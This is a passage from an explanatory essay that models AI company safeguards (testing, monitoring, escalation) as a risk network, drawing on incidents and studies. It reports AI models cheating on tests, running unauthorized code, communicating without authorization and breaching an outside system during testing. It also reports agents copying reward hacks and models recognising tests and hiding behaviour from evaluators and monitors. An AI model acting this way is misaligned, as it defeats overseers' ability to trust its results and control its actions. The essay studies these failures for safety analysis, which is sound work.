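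The findings about the models concern cheating for a higher score, persisting at apparently impossible tasks, communicating without authorization, and adopting other agents' goals. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behavior. The organizational findings are that warnings did not reach the right people, it was not clear enough who could stop a test, and important safeguards did not cover this work.

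OpenAI left some safeguards off on purpose to measure the models' full hacking ability. But its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, also did not run on these tests. OpenAI had used them mainly on coding work and many training runs. The company's practice of protecting internal tests less than products was thus a common cause that weakened several safeguards together.

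OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic because it is based on an event the company has already studied. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the responders traced an alert to its source but let the tests continue. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

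Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so it does not independently confirm any of these organizational findings. OpenAI set the dates they covered and could redact non-public information, but they say they disclosed anything else it removed that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say the agents were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also say they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

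The best evidence about how a leading AI company handled a serious warning therefore comes from the company itself. Much of it is unflattering, which makes it more credible, but it doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the tests could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so an outside authority may still find out. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so it may become possible to compare how the three companies responded.

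### Workload, fatigue and competition

None of these sources has data on fatigue. The index has no indicator for working hours, sleep or staffing levels, and OpenAI's account does not give the number of people on duty or the length of their shifts. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, when many companies have fewer people at work. This is a reason to ask about staffing, but it does not show that anyone was tired or short of help. For now, any value for fatigue in a model of an AI company would be a guess based on other industries.

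Competitive pressure is much better documented, mainly through statements by the people who face it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how they had to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe.

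The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model came close to a dangerous threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. This is direct evidence that competition affects written commitments. Its effect on daily decisions is harder to establish, because leaders may cite competitors to excuse a choice they would have made anyway. Consistently shorter testing periods after a rival's launch would be stronger evidence of that effect.

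### What auditors could see

Much of the missing information exists inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies as well as individual models. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including records of decisions and the division of computing power between projects. Several contributors to the paper work at organizations that already evaluate AI systems, so they have both experience of such work and a stake in it.

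The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for leading companies, involves more confidential information and a broader look at the organization. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

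Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, periodically and again after a serious incident or a new release. An audit's conclusions would lapse once their assumptions no longer held. This partly addresses the problem of scores going out of date.

Audits would be most useful for a risk model if they also covered uneventful releases, because auditors could then count how often staff objected to a release and how often managers overruled them. The counts would still be small. If managers had overruled none of 20 objections, the true rate of overruling could still be as high as about 14%.

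### Do AI companies show normalization of deviance?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's rocket seals as normal, and called the process the normalization of deviance. It is a form of the drift toward failure described earlier. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same process.

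They describe four mechanisms. Under production pressure, the people who urge caution have to prove there is a danger. Past success gives false assurance. The division of work keeps information from people who could act on it. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. Outside oversight loses its independence.

Challenger illustrates the second mechanism. Engineers had seen the seals erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but that record is compatible with a failure probability of up to about 12% per flight. A record of past safety is even weaker evidence for AI, because each new model may be able to do things its predecessors could not.

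The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in only partly fit the analogy. On June 27, staff knew about unexpected behavior and let the tests continue, as NASA's managers had let the shuttle fly with eroding seals. But this happened within weeks, whereas NASA came to accept the erosion over years of reviews. The leaders' ignorance of the message board fits structural secrecy better, because they could not have come to regard it as normal without knowing about it.

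The Boeing analogy is about oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers sometimes overruled their own engineers. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

The resemblance is real, but "erosion" is the wrong word for it, because most AI companies never had a regulator like Boeing's, which had the power to certify aircraft and delegated part of that work. Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI oversight as embryonic. Governments have also intervened. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026. A company that expects such an order is under pressure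 that Boeing mostly did not face until the second crash.

A further weakness is that Barkett and colleagues chose famous disasters as cases because investigators had documented them well. They accept that such cases cannot show how often the four mechanisms end in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these patterns in every industry it covered, including rail and healthcare. If the patterns are that common, finding them at an AI company is weak evidence that the company is more dangerous than a typical railway.

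Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell normalization of deviance from ordinary learning. Changes to a company's safety policy should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. There is evidence of both so far. The weaker pause pledges look like a response to competition, while OpenAI's stricter alert rules followed an incident.

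The test would take time. Suppose half of all policy changes would follow a rival's launch by chance, and 70% would under normalization. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 47 changes, or six years if four companies each revised their policies twice a year. Rivals also launch models so often that nearly any policy change could follow a launch.

### When AI agents do the work

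Human factors now apply to AI agents as well as people. Anthropic uses its strongest models "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and producing data, according to Axios' August report on Model 2. Agents don't get tired, but their working conditions can still change how they behave. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July hacking tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task they had never solved was almost 50 times as likely to come up there as one they had. Giving agents an impossible task seems to have worked much like a performance shaping factor, which people at the company can remove by checking beforehand that the tasks can be solved.

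In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents take less responsibility in a group. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent worked alone, or a manager agent divided the job among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times.

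With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent Claude models and no more than about 5 with two less capable ones. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice harm or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, the average gap across models was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers allowed for these three behaviors, so diffusion of responsibility appears to explain most of it. This may overstate the effect, because an AI model judged the behaviors from transcripts after being told how well each program had performed. Knowing that the outcome was bad may have made it more likely to find lapses, as can happen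 with accident investigators. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help on the sepsis task either. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any agent's work, and to give the whole team a written statement of the safety requirements. This result supports treating authority as a separate factor in a risk model, at least for teams of Claude models, the only ones the study covered. The study also shows that researchers can run experiments to compare ways of organizing agents, which is hardly possible with refineries or nuclear plants.

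Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The main results below come from separate experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
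|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row detected cheating very well, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But it left the rejected work where others could see it, and a third of those others cheated anyway. An analyst who counted only the cheats it caught would overestimate how much it reduced the risk.

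The results also give a rare measurement of dependence between two failures. Under SPAR-H's rule for high dependence, a 4% chance of an error rises to 52% after a related error, while in these results it rose to 94%. The comparison with human error is loose because cheating is a deliberate violation, but a risk model that treated these agents as independent would be badly wrong.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw another agent cheat and received no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Something similar happened during the July incident, when an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code until another agent told it to go ahead.

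The effect varied greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread to 30% of the agents on the first problem, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A company would have to measure the dependence for its own models and kinds of work, and measure it again whenever it replaced a model.

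## A worked risk model of an AI company's safeguards

A network with one node for the company and three for its safeguards can show how much the company's condition could matter. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company. The top event is that an AI model behaves dangerously, for example by breaking out of a test environment, and nobody stops it. Testing before release could reveal the behavior, automatic monitoring could detect it during use, and an employee could notice it and report it to someone with the authority to act.

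Suppose each of these safeguards fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in every 1,000 dangerous behaviors.

### One company behind three safeguards

Now suppose that 80% of companies are in sound condition and 20% are in poor condition, and an outsider cannot tell which are which.

| Condition | Share of companies | Each safeguard fails | All three fail | Contribution to the average |
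|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 5% | 0.000125 | 0.0001 |
| Poor | 20% | 30% | 0.027 | 0.0054 |

The average failure rate of a safeguard is still 10%, but the probability that all three fail is now 0.0055, more than five times as high. Almost all of that probability comes from the poor companies. The hidden node serves the same purpose as WPAM's table of correlations, and, like SAM, it treats management as an influence on people's actions.

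In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) take the extreme case of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always coincide. For three safeguards, the range is one in 1,000 to one in ten. As with the two pumps, records of single failures cannot narrow this range.

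Records of double failures can show whether two safeguards tend to fail together. In the model, testing and monitoring fail together 2% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Once testing has missed a behavior, monitoring therefore has a 20% chance of missing it too, instead of 10%. The NRC makes a similar adjustment when it finds a lapse at a nuclear plant that could have affected all the redundant components in a system. It raises the probability of a common-cause failure, though only within a defined group of components. In the NRC's experience, this increase often accounts for a substantial part of the lapse's importance.

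The diagram also assumes that testing and monitoring can stop a dangerous model without anyone's help. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert and the on-call staff let the tests continue. If every warning has to pass through the staff, the behavior gets through whenever they fail to act, as well as when testing and monitoring both miss it:

P(not stopped) = 1 − (1 − P(both miss)) × (1 − P(staff fail))

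This is 0.05 for a sound company, 0.36 for a poor one and 0.11 on average, about 20 times the earlier result. A failure of escalation is now enough by itself to defeat the safeguards, like the closed valve in the emergency cooling system. The hidden node hardly affects the average now, because assuming independence would also give 0.11. An analyst should therefore find out whether a monitor can halt a model automatically before asking anyone to estimate the effect of safety culture.

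### What an audit adds

Return to the version with three separate safeguards, and suppose that an audit flags 70% of poor companies and 20% of sound ones. It flags 30% of all companies, of which 14 percentage points are poor and 16 are sound. The probability that a flagged company is poor is 0.14 / 0.30 = 0.47, so all three of its safeguards fail with probability

0.47 × 0.027 + 0.53 × 0.000125 = 0.013

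A company that passes the audit is poor with probability 0.06 / 0.70 = 0.086, which gives 0.0024. The flagged and passing groups differ by a factor of about five, although more than half of the flagged companies are sound.

A staged drill is more direct. The organizers plant a dangerous behavior and see whether the monitors catch it. In ten drills, the monitors would miss an average of three at a poor company and none or one at a sound company.

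| Evidence | Probability that the company is poor | Probability that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.0055 |
| Audit: passed | 9% | 0.0024 |
| Audit: flagged | 47% | 0.013 |
| Ten monitoring drills, no misses | 1% | 0.0004 |
| Ten monitoring drills, three misses | 86% | 0.023 |

Ten clean drills lower the estimate far more than a passed audit does. This is partly because the analyst assumes that companies are either sound or poor, and so can infer the quality of testing and escalation from drills of the monitoring alone. Without that assumption, ten clean drills are compatible with a monitoring failure rate of up to 26% and provide no information about testing or escalation.

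### The number that matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Low and high values | Probability that all three fail | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at a sound company | 1% to 10% | 0.0054 to 0.0062 | Drills at companies that cooperate |
| Share of companies in poor condition | 10% to 30% | 0.0028 to 0.0082 | Experts, with some help from audits |
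| Failure rate at a poor company | 20% to 50% | 0.0017 to 0.025 | Experts, unless poor companies allow drills |

The easiest input to measure barely affects the result. The failure rate at a poorly run company affects it most, because the calculation multiplies that rate by itself three times. Poorly run companies are presumably the least willing to let outsiders measure this rate, so experts would have to estimate it. As with the worst case in Risk_OMT, few of them would have seen the condition they were describing.

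At a rate of 50%, even a company that passes the audit has a probability of 0.011, almost as high as a flagged company's at 30%. Some of the increase comes from the average failure rate, which rises from 10% to 14%. But with few enough poor companies to keep the average at 10%, the probability before any audit is still 0.014.

Using a range instead of a single value changes the estimate as well as its uncertainty. If experts think 20%, 30% and 50% are equally likely, the average result is 0.011, twice the result for 30% alone, because 50% raises the average much more than 20% lowers it.

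The 70% and 20% figures for the audit's accuracy also need evidence. To check them, auditors would need another way to tell which companies are poor. They could audit a group of companies, then run drills at the same companies and compare the results.

### Failures that leave no record

Analysts of offshore leaks start from an average frequency, but no such figure exists for AI catastrophes. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws this comparison from its author's experience assessing risks at ExxonMobil. AI companies have benchmarks instead of the years or decades of records that engineers in older industries usually have.

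The essay compares a hidden failure to a flat spare tire, which a driver may not notice until they need it. A dangerous behavior that gets past testing, monitoring and staff may also leave no record, because nobody noticed it.

Counting the behaviors that safeguards caught would not solve the problem. Suppose there were 1,000 dangerous behaviors, testing caught 900, monitoring caught 900, and both caught 820 of the same behaviors. A standard way to estimate unseen cases from two overlapping lists assumes that the lists are independent. Here it would give an estimate of about 8 behaviors missed by both safeguards, when they actually missed 20.

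The best reply is to study events short of a catastrophe. In the model, failures of exactly two of the three safeguards are about eight times as common as failures of all three. Drills avoid the problem of unseen cases because the organizers know what they planted. Vatn's method for offshore maintenance, which compares failures with the grades in force when they occurred, could then estimate how failure rates depend on a company's condition.

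Incident reports could supply realistic cases for the drills. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which arose because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They also suggested legally protecting developers that disclose a risk before they have a fix. Incident reports would show how safeguards fail but not how often, as with accident reports in other industries.

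The small number of companies is a harder problem to solve. If two of nine leading developers turned out to be poor, the long-run share of poor developers could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%. That uncertainty alone would put the result between 0.0009 and 0.016. Analysts could study individual releases instead of whole companies, but releases from one company share the same managers. If the outcomes of those releases have a correlation of 0.5, ten releases provide about as much information as two independent ones. Researchers can run experiments with thousands of AI agents, but these would show how agents fail together, not how executives respond to a warning.

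### Tests that models and companies can recognize

A pump works the same way in a test as in normal use, but an AI model may not. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in real use because someone is checking, or worse because nothing is at stake.

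This has already limited what testers can conclude. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Suppose a model recognizes the situation and hides its behavior 20% of the time. If the concealment defeats only the testing, the probability that all three safeguards fail rises from 0.0055 to 0.0084. If it also defeats the monitoring, the probability rises to 0.024. A common cause of failure inside the AI model could therefore matter as much as one inside the company.

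A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior, and another that found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In a third experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Testers can also use Li and colleagues' method to find which of their tests are easy to recognize.

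These findings justify keeping test results in a risk model. But concealment still needs its own node, and a low rate of concealment in one AI model is weak evidence of a low rate in the next.

The safeguards may also share an AI model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews the evidence on whether such checks are independent. In a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that people had written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A recent study ran a similar experiment with 12 AI models and 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half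 as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Another study found that different AI models make more similar errors as they become more capable. A company that uses one developer's AI for testing and another's for monitoring may therefore gain some independence, but less than it expects.

Companies can also learn what an audit looks for. If poor companies improve their paperwork until the audit flags only 30% of them, a company that passes has a true probability of 0.0049. An analyst who still believed the audit flags 70% would report 0.0024. Unannounced drills are harder to prepare for than a review of documents. They would also catch poor companies that are not trying to deceive anyone, which matters because, as Barkett and colleagues argue, an organization can comply fully with every safety process and still drift toward failure.

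### Companies that keep changing

None of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old, and their staff, products and safeguards change quickly. Suppose that each month a sound company has a 2.5% chance of becoming poor and a poor one has a 10% chance of recovering. The overall share of poor companies stays at 20%, but a passed audit becomes weaker evidence that a company is sound. After six months, the estimate for a company that passed has risen from 0.0024 to 0.0041, which means the audit has lost more than half of its effect.

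Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. They also wanted a record of the assumptions and evidence behind each number. In the three-safeguard model, a much more capable AI model, a new monitoring system or the departure of the head of testing could each trigger new drills. These drills would keep the estimate closer to the company's current condition, provided someone outside the company learns of the change.

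Competition adds a loop. A company that cuts its testing may launch sooner, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. For illustration, let

chance that a company is poor = 0.1 + 0.5 × share of its rivals that are poor

This is stable at 20%. Suppose pressure from investors then raises the 0.1 to 0.15. If the rivals stayed as they were, the company's chance of being poor would rise to 25%. Once all the companies have responded to one another, it settles at 30%, and the average probability that all three safeguards fail rises to 0.0082. The loop can also amplify improvements. A rule that lowered the 0.1 to 0.05 for every company would eventually cut the share of poor companies to 10%, while a model without the loop would predict 15%.

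A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so modelers usually repeat the nodes for each period, as in the tunnel model. Rivals' conduct in one quarter can then affect the company in the next. The calculation is easy, but nobody has measured the 0.5 value.

Competition may make safeguards more likely to fail together, as well as more likely to fail individually. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training AI models to behave safely and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three methods that are cheap to use with current systems shared five of these conditions. Two methods with fewer weaknesses in common were expensive or reduced performance, so a company in a race has a reason to avoid them. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers training methods, not testing or monitoring.

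### Choosing between remedies

A company might use the model to decide what to improve. The table shows the probability that a dangerous behavior gets through after each of four changes, for three values of the failure rate at a poor company.

| Change | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0017 | 0.0055 | 0.025 |
| Halve the share of poor companies | 0.0009 | 0.0028 | 0.013 |
| Halve one safeguard's failure rate | 0.0009 | 0.0028 | 0.013 |
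| Add a fourth safeguard inside the company | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.013 |
| Add an outside safeguard that always fails 30% of the time | 0.0005 | 0.0017 | 0.0075 |

The outside safeguard fails three times as often as the average internal one, but it is about as useful when the poor-state rate is 30% and clearly better when the rate is 50%. It is never worse than second best, even though the probabilities in the first row differ by a factor of 15. However, the choice between the two kinds of fourth safeguard depends on the poor-state rate, which experts would have to guess.

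The table leaves out cost, and it assumes the company's condition has no effect on the outside safeguard. An evaluator that depends on the company for access, time or information would fall between the last two rows.

Halving the share of poor companies is the least certain remedy because it works only if the hidden node is a cause and not just a label. Kroll and colleagues question treating culture as a component, so a company would do better to evaluate a specific change that it could test in drills, such as giving the head of testing the power to delay a release.

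Building several models is another way to check a ranking. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the remedies in the same order. Agreement between the models is stronger evidence for the ranking if they use different assumptions and draw on different experts.

### Conditions for release

The absolute numbers matter more for a release decision, because it needs a pass mark. Suppose a regulator allowed a release only if the probability that all three safeguards fail was below 0.005. If experts put the failure rate at poor companies at 30%, a company that passed its audit would have a probability of 0.0024 and would qualify. At 50%, its probability would be 0.011 and it would not qualify. The company and the regulator would then be arguing about the failure rate at poor companies, which neither can measure.

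Jackson and colleagues suggest that thresholds may call for cautious assumptions and upper estimates, while directional estimates may be enough for setting priorities. A regulator could also base the condition on something people can observe, for example by requiring ten drills of each safeguard and allowing at most three failures across all 30 drills.

| Company | Passes the audit | Passes the 30 drills |
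|---|---|---|
| Sound (each safeguard fails 5% of the time) | 80% | 94% |
| Poor (30%) | 30% | 1% |

If the failure rate at poor companies is really 50%, almost none would pass the drills, so this condition is much less sensitive to the experts' guess. Its main weakness is with companies that fall between the two conditions. A company whose safeguards each fail 15% of the time would pass about a third of the time, and a dangerous behavior would get through all three safeguards with probability 0.003. The drills also need to resemble real incidents closely enough that neither staff nor the AI model can easily tell them apart.

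Drill results could form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests, so a safety case should begin with design and continue until the system is retired. They also reject the suggestion that arguments about organizational culture matter only for less capable AI, since a powerful system that people do not fully understand depends more on the organization around it.

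For the three-safeguard risk model, the company would need to repeat the drills after release and decide beforehand what result would lead it to restrict or withdraw the AI model. Otherwise the safety case may become "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that confirms a decision someone has already made.

### Publishing a probability of catastrophe

MIRI's essay asks AI companies to state their residual risk, the risk they think remains after all their precautions. Its author knew of no major AI company that had done so. The author roughly estimates that the highest risk oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. The case for disclosure does not depend on the author's view that superintelligent AI is very likely to cause human extinction. A company that says its precautions are sufficient has implicitly accepted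 some level of risk, and others can reasonably ask what it is.

The 0.0055 is a probability per dangerous behavior. To turn it into a yearly probability of catastrophe, an analyst also needs the number of dangerous behaviors per year and the chance that one becomes a catastrophe if nobody stops it. With ten behaviors a year and a chance of 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1 in 18,000 per year. If the 1 in 1,000 could be off by up to a factor of 100 in either direction, the result could be anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 1.8 million.

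The essay describes how engineers often round probabilities to the nearest power of ten, which avoids false precision. Even that is too precise here, because changing only the failure rate at poor companies moves the three-safeguard result by more than a factor of ten, before the analyst accounts for the two other unknowns.

An industry average would also mislead. A dangerous behavior gets through about once in 8,000 cases at a sound company and once in 37 at a poor one, so a poor company that published the average of 1 in 180 would understate its risk by a factor of five.

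A company can still publish something useful. It could define the catastrophe, as a California law does with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and give a range for the risk, the results of its drills and the assumptions that affect the range most. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favored sharing the general findings of risk models widely and giving details that could help attackers only to trusted technical bodies. Knowing how often a company's escalation process fails would seldom help an attacker much, so security is little reason to keep that rate secret.
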